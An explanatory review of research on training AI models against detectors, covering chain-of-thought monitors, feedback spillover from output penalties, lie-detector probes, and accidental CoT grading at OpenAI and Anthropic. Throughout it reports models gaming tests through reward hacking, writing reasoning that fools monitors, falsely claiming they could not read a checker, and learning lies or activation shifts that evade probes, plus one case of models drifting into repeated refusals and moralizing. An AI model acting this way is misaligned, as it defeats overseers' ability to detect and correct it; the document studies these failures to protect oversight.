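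A similar experiment shows the effects of light and heavy training pressure in a single run. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Python exercises with two visible tests and one hidden test. A program that passed only the visible tests earned full reward and counted as a hack. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a few such hacks, and they also rewarded it when a monitor judged its reasoning honest. The model hacked less for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps. Then it learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor and went back to hacking, so a developer who stopped at step 400 would have thought the monitor was working.

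### How a penalty on the output reaches the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, late 2025) shows that penalizing only outputs can still obfuscate the chain of thought, even though an output filter doesn't read it. The paper calls this effect feedback spillover and describes two ways it can happen.

One way that training on outputs may change the unseen reasoning is through generalization. The same weights produce both, so training that makes a model less likely to write "I read the answer file" in its output may make it less likely to write that in its reasoning too.

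The other way involves how the algorithm assigns credit. If a model writes reasoning $z$ and then an output $o$ in response to a prompt $x$, an ordinary policy gradient multiplies one advantage $A$ by the gradient for the whole text:

$$A\,\nabla_\theta\left[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, z)\right]$$

Training therefore reinforces or discourages the reasoning according to the output's reward. This matters because the output depends on the reasoning before it. For example, a model that has just written about a hack is more likely to mention it in its answer.

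Suppose a model hacks every time. Half the time its reasoning is explicit about the hack, and half the time its reasoning doesn't mention it. The output mentions the hack 80% of the time after explicit reasoning and 20% of the time after silent reasoning. Every hack gets a reward of 1, and the developer subtracts 1 if the output mentions it. The average reward is then 0.2 after explicit reasoning, 0.8 after silent reasoning, and 0.5 overall, so the advantage is −0.3 for explicit reasoning and +0.3 for silent reasoning. Multiplying by the probability of each, as in the earlier three-answer example, gives pushes of −0.15 and +0.15. Training makes the model's reasoning less explicit, although nobody scored the reasoning and the model hacks as often as before.

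### The experiments on spillover

In early experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on logic puzzles. One puzzle described several objects, said which ones set off a detector, and asked about a new object. The model reasoned, answered and gave a short explanation. It lost reward if the explanation contained the word "detector". In some runs the word also disappeared completely from the reasoning. That shows spillover but not concealment, because a model can solve the puzzle without using the word.

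In a second task, the model had to work out the size of an island on a grid and submit the number to a small checking program. The researchers had added a random amount to the stored answer, so an honest solution always failed. The model could succeed only by reading the stored answer, which the program labeled "ground truth", or by rewriting the program. When the researchers penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost vanished from the reasoning too. The model still read the stored answer, and its success rate did not fall.

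Penalizing a phrase is crude, so another experiment used a language-model judge. The judge saw only the model's short explanation of each command, not the command itself or the chain of thought, and the model lost reward if the explanation mentioned reading the checking program. Over training, the model mentioned this less in both its explanations and its reasoning. It often wrote that it couldn't read the program in the same turn that it read it. Models trained without the penalty didn't make these false claims, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them.

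Models trained with the judge's penalty passed about 83% of the tasks, 11 percentage points less than models trained without it. But in one run that lasted four times as long, the pass rate reached 87%, so the model may only need more training to hack well without discussing it. The phrase penalties produced spillover on the first attempt, while the judge's penalty took several attempts, mainly because the researchers had trouble writing instructions that made the output penalty work properly.

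These results all come from one small model on toy tasks, with penalties for what the model said about its actions instead of for the actions. Real filters can also end up penalizing explanations but not behavior, even though that is bad design. A language-model judge that relies on the explanation in an answer will penalize an openly described hack more often than a disguised one, and Wong and colleagues found that hacks that fooled their judge often came with reassuring explanations.

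### Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning

Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each mechanism. To limit generalization, they used two models, a "mind" that writes the reasoning and a "face" that reads it and writes the output. The two don't share weights, so a change in how the face writes can't alter the mind directly. In the early tests on the detector puzzle, using two models sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs.

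The other remedy, reward targeting, applies both the task reward and the penalty to the output tokens, but only the task reward to the reasoning tokens. In the example above, both kinds of reasoning lead to a task reward of 1, so both get an advantage of zero and the push toward silence disappears. Using separate models without reward targeting wouldn't remove that push, because training would still reward the mind for reasoning that leads the face to write unflagged outputs.

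The published paper reports that the remedies gave a better combination of readable reasoning and task performance than ordinary training. However, running two models takes more compute, and reward targeting leaves the weights shared, so some generalization can continue.

Reward targeting may also weaken a useful penalty. If the penalty is for the hack itself and the model decides to hack while reasoning, the developer wants training to discourage that decision. With reward targeting, the penalty trains the model only to write an honest output after planning a dishonest one. The reasoning would still show the plan to hack, but a monitor might then raise many alarms about hacks that never happen.

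### Can obfuscation spread to other tasks?

Developers often penalize outputs in only a few training environments, such as those where they have noticed a problem. *Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Learned from Output Supervision Can Generalise to Unseen Tasks*, published by Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues in January 2026, tests whether the effect on reasoning spreads to other tasks. Their models learned to exploit flaws such as leaked answers without mentioning this in their reasoning. On new tasks with different opportunities to hack, the models also hacked and left it out of their reasoning, even when the penalty had applied only to their final actions.

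A developer therefore can't assume that an output penalty in one kind of coding task leaves the reasoning informative in others. Checking this requires testing the chain of thought on tasks that didn't have the penalty but do offer a chance to hack.

### Reasoning that never mentions the hack

A model's reasoning can also become a poor guide to its behavior when nobody penalizes anything. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with rewards that depended only on the output and contradicted the models' instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the model earned reward only for exceeding it. In another, the model compared two answers that people had liked equally, and earned reward for choosing the one written by Gemini over the one written by Claude. In a coding task, it earned reward for passing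 some tests but not all of them. They also trained copies of each model with a correct reward for comparison.

The models trained with the flawed reward learned to hack, and a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the writing task, models planned how to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. On the coding task, the reasoning in some runs shrank to phrases like "Output code". On the comparison task, a stronger monitor did not detect more hacks, because the reasoning rarely mentioned who had written the answers.

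These models reasoned about the prompt as they had before, and the reward changed what they did afterward, so they may not have learned to conceal anything. A simple habit such as favoring Gemini doesn't require a written plan, so the reward doesn't train the model to write one. The monitor did slightly worse on average when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt but kept rewarding long answers, so its failures didn't depend on a direct contradiction between prompt and reward.

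Sometimes the reasoning influenced the hack in a way the monitor missed. Yan and Hewitt gave the original, untrained models reasoning from the writing task and let them finish the answer. Reasoning that only listed many topics to cover led to overlong answers about as often as reasoning that openly stated an aim to exceed the limit.

Anwar and colleagues also found that reasoning became misleading without any penalty in two of their three main environments. One consisted of hard mathematics problems where the checker accepted any negative number. The model wrote plausible reasoning with correct intermediate steps, then gave a negative answer. Its instructions included a hint that negative answers would pass, so it had no need to work this out in its reasoning. In the other environment, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean and earned reward for any result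 that compiled, even a trivial one. A monitor of the reasoning made the problem worse in both environments.

An experiment on spillover therefore needs a control group without the penalty. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a general loss of information for an effect of the filter. The island task's runs without a penalty provide this control, at least for the model's false claims about what it could read.

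### Training a model to state what the reward favors

Yan and Hewitt's remedy doesn't require the developer to know what is wrong with the reward. They collect outputs and their rewards from a first training run and ask a language model to propose eight descriptions of what the reward favors. They add each description to the original model's prompts and keep the one that most increases that model's reward. For the comparison task, one resulting description was that the reward favored Gemini's answer "regardless of response quality".

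They next train a fresh copy of the model. The model writes half of its answers to each prompt with the description in view, but the update trains it to produce all of them from the prompt alone. It learns to bring up the description in its reasoning without being shown it. The table averages the results over the three models. The score is the share of reasoning that the monitor flags in models trained with the flawed reward, multiplied by the share it does not flag in models trained with the correct reward.

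| Task | Hacking, ordinary training | Hacking, with description | Score, ordinary training | Score, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the word limit | 100% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Favoring Gemini | 98% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Failing some tests | 62% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The models still hacked almost as often, but the monitor now flagged 85% of hacks instead of 18%. These models aren't fit for release, but their reasoning can help a developer find and fix the flaw in the reward. The monitor still raised false alarms. On the comparison task, the correct reward favored scoring both answers equally, and the monitor treated accurate descriptions of this as suspicious.

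### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues propose a more general remedy, which rewards the model when its reasoning helps predict its output. They use conditional mutual information, $I(O; Z \mid X)$, which measures how much knowing the reasoning $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the output $O$ when the prompt $X$ is already known.

They also prove why some such information is necessary. Let $Y$ be the property a monitor looks for, such as whether an answer is a hack, and let $\delta$ be the most that reading the reasoning can add to the accuracy of an ideal monitor that has seen the prompt. Then

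$$\delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats of information about hacking, for example, reading it can raise the accuracy of detecting hacking by at most 20 percentage points. Hacking is a property of the output, so reasoning that contains no information about the output contains none about hacking. But reasoning can predict many details of an output without showing whether it is a hack.

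To estimate the information, the algorithm samples 16 pieces of reasoning and their outputs for each prompt. It then compares how likely an output is after its own reasoning with its average likelihood after all 16:

$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other pieces of reasoning, the average is about 0.14 and the estimate is about 1.7. If the output is equally likely whichever reasoning comes before it, the estimate is zero, so a model that writes varied, genuine-looking solutions and then always answers −1 would score zero.

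But a model that openly planned to answer −1 every time would also earn no reward, because any of its plans would predict the answer equally well. The reward therefore favors varied answers as well as plans that openly state the answer. This may partly explain why the reward reduced hacking when many problems had the same easy hack.

Anwar and colleagues added this reward to training runs in which the model also earned reward for passing the monitor. On the Python exercises, the model gradually stopped hacking. On the mathematics problems, hacking never emerged, and on the Lean task it was less common but did not disappear. The monitor stayed accurate on the first two tasks, performing about as well as when the researchers used the true labels to reward reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict. These runs put direct pressure on the reasoning, so they don't show how well the method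 would counter spillover from an output filter.

A separate judge rated how completely each model's reasoning explained its answer, from 0 to 4.

| Reward | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The mathematics column gives reason to be cautious about this kind of rating. Models trained against the monitor produced reasoning that fooled it, yet they scored almost as well as models trained with the added reward. The judge may have mistaken convincing reasoning for complete reasoning.

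A model could also raise the mutual information by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, the researchers told gpt-oss-120b that the grader rewarded reasoning that let it predict the answer. The reasoning then contained the answer at least twice in 55.1% of cases, up from 3.8%. The judge classified only about 1% of cases as deliberate gaming, but a more capable model might learn about the reward without being told.

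The method can partly repair a model that already hides its hacks. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to fool a monitor on the Python exercises, so that the monitor caught only 1.4% of its hacks. They rewarded mutual information, with extra weight on the least informative reasoning. They also limited how far the model could change what it does after a given piece of reasoning, which makes it harder for the model to invent a private code. Afterward, the monitor caught 37.4% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.9% of other answers. Without the limit, it caught 54.5% but wrongly flagged 20.1%. When the model was simply trained to write longer reasoning, the monitor caught only 3.9% of hacks.

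### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought when it trains reasoning models. In 2026, an automated scan of past training runs found that the company had accidentally broken this policy. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected models as the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The error did not affect GPT-5.5. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

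Redwood Research reviewed a draft of OpenAI's post, and OpenAI added information in response to its questions. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports, citing the post, that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also describes the evidence that reassured OpenAI. Showing the reasoning to the graders had no easily measured effect on their scores, and a standard measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in several experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than any released model, and the traits it examined changed little.

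Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern. Its main objection was that every test could miss a rare effect. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers its score only in those. They would make up 0.0015% of all episodes. (The review's figure is ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Neither the grader's average scores nor a general measure of monitorability would change much. But a large company's training run is so long that even this share might teach the model not to mention the wish.

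The comparison of grader scores was also too coarse to rule out such an effect. Redwood thinks two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree about 3% of the time even if neither sees the reasoning, so a 1% change caused by seeing it could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI's experiments with deliberate grading looked at traits such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but a model might learn to drop a rare, incriminating remark much faster than it learns to sound confident.

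Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had suppressed something like this. Even if it had, the reasoning would probably still show a harmful action that needed planning. The more serious effect would be the loss of evidence that the model had bad goals. Developers would want that evidence before training the model's successors on its outputs.

### Anthropic's errors and Redwood's criticism

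A month before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported a larger exposure. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which score the quality of answers. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

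Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how the model reasons. In one test, a model tries to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing. When Mythos Preview wrote a long chain of thought, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error contributed to the model's ability to keep secrets, but Mythos Preview was also far more capable than those earlier models. In a different test, replacing the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase didn't reduce its performance, so it wasn't hiding useful steps in its choice of words.

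Reasoning habits can also come from older models. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Filters with access to the chain of thought also screened some of the transcripts. A company that stops grading reasoning may therefore still be training new models on reasoning shaped by earlier grading.

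Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that this was not the first such failure. Another error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid exposing it. Redwood praised Anthropic for reporting the errors and acknowledged that Anthropic's safety case relied little on the chain of thought. But it criticized the company's processes, because a company that can't keep one signal out of training may also be training on its safety tests without knowing it.

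Redwood Research argues that the largest error should have been easy to catch. If someone had inspected what the reward code received in 100 random episodes, they would have had about a one in 4,000 chance of missing an error that affected 8% of episodes. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. To catch errors like that one, Redwood suggests an automatic test that alters the reasoning in recorded episodes and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that one person could build a fairly reliable process in a couple of weeks.

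Such a test detects only direct grading. It would miss feedback spillover, because the reward doesn't change when only the reasoning changes. In its review of OpenAI's post, Redwood said that spillover and inherited habits could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, made a similar guess about Anthropic. He thinks that Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that training on outputs is a larger cause than the accidents. Claude doesn't separate thinking from answering very strictly and sometimes thinks in the output, where graders are supposed to look. To test this guess, a company could train two copies of a model with the same output penalties, apply reward targeting to only one, and compare what their reasoning reveals.

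## When does training against a detector produce better behavior, and when evasion?

Training against a detector tends to improve a model's behavior when behaving well is an easier way to earn reward than evading the detector. Which is easier depends on what else the developer rewards, how many bad outputs the detector misses, how freely the model can search for those outputs, and whether the model can change what the detector reads.

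### Rewards that pull against each other

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict, before training, whether reinforcement learning will make a model's chain of thought less useful for monitoring. They split the reward into two parts. The output reward, such as a reward for a program that passes its tests, depends only on the final output. The chain-of-thought reward, such as a penalty when a monitor finds a plan to cheat, depends only on the reasoning text.

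The rewards for reasoning and for output conflict if reasoning that scores well can't describe the steps the model needs for a high-scoring output. If only a hack passes the tests and the monitor penalizes any mention of hacking, the model can earn both rewards only by hacking without writing about it. The rewards are orthogonal if some reasoning can both score well and describe those steps. For example, a model rewarded for reasoning in capital letters can still describe a hack in capitals. The rewards are aligned if reasoning that scores well also leads to better outputs, as when a developer rewards sound steps in an argument. The researchers predicted that only conflicting rewards would make the reasoning less informative.

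The tests used two tasks, planting backdoors in code and tracking a series of coin flips. In the coin-flip task, one conflicting reward was a length penalty that pushed the model into abbreviations too ambiguous for a reader to follow. As predicted, monitoring became much less accurate under conflicting rewards and stayed accurate under the others. Conflicting rewards were also harder for the models to learn from, which may explain why some earlier experiments that put pressure on the reasoning saw no obfuscation.

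Whether two rewards conflict can depend on the model's ability. If a model can solve a coding problem, honest reasoning earns reward from both the tests and the monitor. If it can't, only a hack will pass the tests, so the two rewards may conflict on hard problems but not on easy ones. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems reduced hacking, although their monitors judged outputs rather than reasoning.

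The framework applies mainly when the model needs its written reasoning to produce the output. It doesn't cover simple habits such as favoring Gemini's answers, a habit Yan and Hewitt's models learned without writing about it. The framework also assumes that rewarding the output doesn't change how the reasoning is worded, which the experiments on feedback spillover contradict. A developer can use the framework to reject some reward designs, but a design that passes may still damage the chain of thought.

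### When a lie detector labels the training data

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a case where lying is rewarded only if the detector misses it. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

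They used 5% of the data to train a lie detector, which was a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The detector then helped label the rest. The simulation assumed that a cheap labeler, who prefers a convincing lie to the truth, judged the unflagged answers, and that an expert, who prefers the truth, judged the flagged ones. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The probability that the lie won a comparison with the truth was

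$$P = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

which comes to 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one.

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these comparisons in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model to favor the winning answer in each stored pair. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method Wong and colleagues also used, needs a reward model, which Cundy and Gleave trained on the pairs. The model being trained writes its own answers and learns from the reward model's scores, so it can produce lies that aren't in the pairs. The table shows three of the trained models. The third column follows from the labeling rule, and the last column is the share of lies in each model's answers to 100 prompts.

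| Training | Detector's recall | Comparisons the lie wins | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

At 57% recall, the average reward for a lie is 2 × 0.43 − 0.57 = 0.29, much less than for the truth. Lying more often without regard to the detector would not have increased the GRPO model's reward, so the model must have learned which lies the detector misses. Nearly all its lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but raised more false alarms. This gives some support to Ball and Haupt's warning about rewarding a model only for getting past a filter.

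GRPO models lied more than 85% of the time when the detector's recall was below about 75%. DPO models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall, probably because they couldn't experiment to find which lies evaded the detector.

High recall makes undetected lies so rare that the reward model has trouble learning what they have in common. Out of 60,000 lies, a detector with 68% recall misses about 19,000, and one with 99% recall misses 600. The incentive to lie remains, since an undetected lie is still rewarded more than the truth. When Cundy and Gleave used a stronger reward model with access to the true rewards, the trained models generally lied more at the same recall. The GRPO models' honesty therefore depended partly on a reward model that hadn't fully learned what the labelers rewarded.

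### Keeping the model close to where it started

Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$R - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If training reaches the formula's optimum, it multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta R/\beta}$, where $\Delta R$ is the difference in their rewards.

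Suppose the starting model tells an undetectable lie 1% of the time and the truth otherwise, and the reward model scores the lie 0.3 higher. The lie's share after training then depends heavily on $\beta$. It rises to about 4% when $\beta$ is 0.2, 17% when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 80% when $\beta$ is 0.05.

Cundy and Gleave found that with a detector of about 70% recall, the result depended on $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. When $\beta$ was below 0.05, about 90% of the model's answers were undetected lies, and the share of lies fell toward zero as $\beta$ rose. At 91% recall, $\beta$ mattered much less. The penalty helped because the starting model was fairly honest. If the starting model had been deceptive, the same penalty would have made the deception harder to train away.

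*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more capable models find the rare lies that a good detector misses, using Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and allowing each the same amount of drift. With a detector of 99% recall, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. At 80% recall or less, larger reward models were better at recognizing undetected lies, but larger models were also more honest before reinforcement learning began, which more than made up for this.

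A cheaper version of the method, which rejects every flagged answer without asking an expert, worked about as well. False alarms were a bigger problem. When the researchers trained the detector on a different dataset from the one it had to label, it flagged over 30% of truthful answers for Qwen models at 90% recall. They ran few experiments on the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, so its result is less certain than the overall trend.

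### Can the model change what the probe reads?

Both studies ran the lie detector on the original model's activations, so the trained model could learn to write different lies but couldn't fool the detector by changing its own activations. A probe that reads the activations of the model being trained could be fooled this way.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) added deception probes to reinforcement learning in two ways. They either subtracted an ordinary penalty from the reward or trained through the probe, using its gradient to adjust the model's activations. According to Wong and colleagues, either method could produce honesty or obfuscation. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that a strong enough drift penalty or probe penalty prevented the obfuscation.

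Wong and colleagues found, contrary to Taufeeque and colleagues, that an ordinary penalty is enough to make a model shift its activations away from the probe, even though an ordinary policy gradient doesn't directly train a model to evade a probe. Models in their screening runs hacked without shifting their activations, which suggests that the penalty, and not the hacking alone, caused the shift. The tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Wong and colleagues note that earlier experiments, including those by Taufeeque and colleagues, encouraged hacking with prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties, while their own did not.

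More generally, Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, found that models can learn to evade some kinds of probes but not others.

One possible defense is to keep updating the probe as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this on a Llama model without its refusals, a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse, and Qwen3-14B, which the researchers trained to be more honest. All the training went through the probe. The probe gives each token a score $z$, which is positive if the token looks harmful or dishonest, and the model's loss is

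$$\max(0,\, 1 + z)$$

A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, and one that scores −1 or lower adds nothing. A second term limits how much the model changes on ordinary instructions.

With a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero, but the Llama and Mistral models still answered many harmful requests. Training had moved their activations across the probe's boundary without a matching change in behavior. In other runs, the researchers updated the probe after every training step, using the same labeled texts but the current model's activations. Shifting the activations then lowered the loss much less, because the probe was updated to match, and the answers became far less harmful. Qwen's score on an honesty test, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it has said it believes, rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

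But some of the less harmful answers were still poor. The selected versions of the models trained with updated probes explicitly refused no more than 1% of harmful requests. One model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were garbled. The probe discouraged harmful content but gave the model no example of a good answer. The honesty training produced better answers, which stayed coherent and often challenged false claims in the prompt.

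### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to teach Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models.

In their system, one probe finds the factual claims in a long answer and another estimates how likely each is to be false. When a claim looks false, the model is prompted separately to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward is that score multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance. The probes were trained to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. The researchers estimated that using Gemini itself as the judge would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

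The complete system reduced hallucinations (false claims) by 58%, as judged by Gemini, when it chose the best of 32 possible revisions for each claim. Only 10 points of this reduction came from a change in the model's disposition, meaning that it made fewer false claims even without revisions. Another 35 points came from inserting the revisions while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the revisions themselves.

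The 10-point improvement appears to be real. The trained model made as many factual claims as the original, about 63 per answer, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims. Gemini preferred its answers to the original's in 50.9% of comparisons, which suggests their general quality didn't fall.

The reward probes read the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't directly change the activations behind its reward. After training, the probes chose revisions about as well from the trained model's own activations as from the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model found it easier to learn the behavior than to evade the probes, but say more training might change this. One weakness is that Gemini both supplied the probes' training labels and judged the results, so the labels and judgments could share mistakes,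 though the researchers checked many of the labels by hand.

A probe did much less to reduce hallucination in Wong and colleagues' biography task, where inventing facts raised the reward. Gemma, by contrast, earned nothing for extra claims, and if it didn't know the right fact, it could still earn reward by retracting the wrong one. This may be why its training favored honesty. But the probes also differed. The one in the biography task ran on the model being trained and missed most of the hacks as they emerged.

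Reading a frozen model doesn't prevent every problem. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tests the same kind of reward on harmful behavior. The size of a Llama model's activations stayed within 3% of the original, but after extended training its answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals. These answers got low harmfulness scores but were of little use.

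### Does training on a detector destroy it as evidence?

Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's outputs, never on its reasoning or the tools they use to interpret it. A detector is good evidence as long as training hasn't rewarded the model for evading it. Once training penalizes what the detector flags, a developer who sees the flags stop can't tell whether the model has improved or learned to hide the problem. Mowshowitz expects a model to stop misbehaving under light pressure but to learn to avoid getting caught under heavy pressure. OpenAI's experiments with penalties on the chain of thought followed that pattern.

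Mowshowitz also objects to less direct uses of a detector. If a developer fixes the loopholes that a monitor reveals in a training task, the remaining loopholes are the ones the monitor missed, so the model can learn only hacks that the monitor doesn't catch. OpenAI's researchers raised this possibility about their own work but had found no evidence of it.

Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the study by Wong and colleagues, argues in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026) that researchers should find out how serious these risks are. Nanda doesn't claim that companies should already use the technique on their leading models. All training optimizes some imperfect stand-in for good behavior, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow this with outputs but forbid it with internals. A model's internals might also show whether it behaved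 well for the right reason or only because it knew it was in training.

Nanda expects training to favor whichever strategy is easiest to learn. If a model can do well only by breaking the detector, the detector must be very robust, but if the model can also do well by behaving as intended, breaking the detector only has to be harder than learning the intended behavior. This resembles the DeepMind framework's distinction between conflicting rewards and other kinds, and it fits the difference between Gemma's self-correction and hacking on hard coding problems.

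Goodfire's work was one cause of the dispute. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) presents the company's approach as a possible case of the forbidden technique, but notes that Goodfire proposes to split a training update into meaningful components and choose which to apply, instead of penalizing thoughts that a detector flags. It is still unclear whether this avoids the problem.

Training against a detector doesn't always prevent new detectors from working. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fitted new probes to the trained models and measured their accuracy by AUC, as Wang did for judges. For harmfulness, the new probes had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, they had 0.98 and 0.99, compared with 0.99. New probes could also detect harmfulness after a model had evaded a frozen probe.

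Nanda worried more about updated probes than frozen ones, because repeated updating could eventually leave a model that no probe can read. That didn't happen in these experiments, and Nanda correctly guessed that updating would make the training more effective. But the training changed only a small add-on to each model and limited drift, so it put much less pressure on the internals than a large company's training run might.

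The main AUC test also used stored examples of harmful and harmless text. It shows that the trained model still represents the two differently, but it is weaker evidence that a new probe would catch any harmful outputs the model still writes. Fitting a new probe also requires labeled examples of the bad behavior, which a developer may not have if the model has found a new way to misbehave.

Other evidence supports Mowshowitz's warning. In one run by Wong and colleagues, a probe's recall on stored examples of hacks fell by almost half, even though the model never hacked.

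Critics who replied to Nanda also worry that companies will adopt any technique that seems to stop reward hacking unless someone has shown that it causes obfuscation. Nanda answers that other researchers could easily test whether it does, and considers this a high priority. The accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic is a reason to take the critics seriously, since both companies had trouble keeping a signal out of training even after deciding to.

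### Holding one detector back

A compromise is to train on one detector and keep another only for testing. Cundy and Gleave recommend this for anyone who uses a lie detector to label training data. This approach works only if the two detectors make different mistakes.

Suppose a model writes 100 bad outputs, and detectors A and B each miss 20. If their mistakes are independent, B misses 4 of the 20 that A misses. If the detectors have similar weaknesses, B might miss 10 of them. Suppose training against A then leaves only the kinds of bad output that A misses. B's recall stays at 80% in the first case but falls to 50% in the second, although nobody trained against B. Before training, a developer should therefore measure B's recall on the outputs that A misses as well as its overall recall.

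The held-out judges that Wong and colleagues tested had this problem, losing accuracy when the model learned to fool a different judge. All were language models reading the same text, so they probably shared weaknesses. A probe might be a better held-out test for a model trained against a judge, and a judge might be better for one trained against a probe. In the discussion under the post, Nanda similarly says that other kinds of probe may still work after a linear one fails. The results with lie detectors are encouraging. When Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained their probe on the trained models' activations, they found about the same rate of undetected deception as before.

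Developers also weaken a held-out detector when they act on its results. Suppose half of training runs produce a bad model, and the detector flags 90% of bad models and no good ones. A model that passes has about a 9% chance of being bad. If nine runs in ten produce a bad model, the chance rises to 47%. A model that passes after a long series of failures therefore deserves much less trust than one that passes on the first attempt.

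Even so, discarding whole runs puts far less pressure on the detector than a penalty does, because it uses one verdict per run, while a penalty uses one for every answer the model writes in training. The pressure increases if developers keep adjusting the training until the held-out detector stops flagging the model, because each change is then based on the previous verdict.
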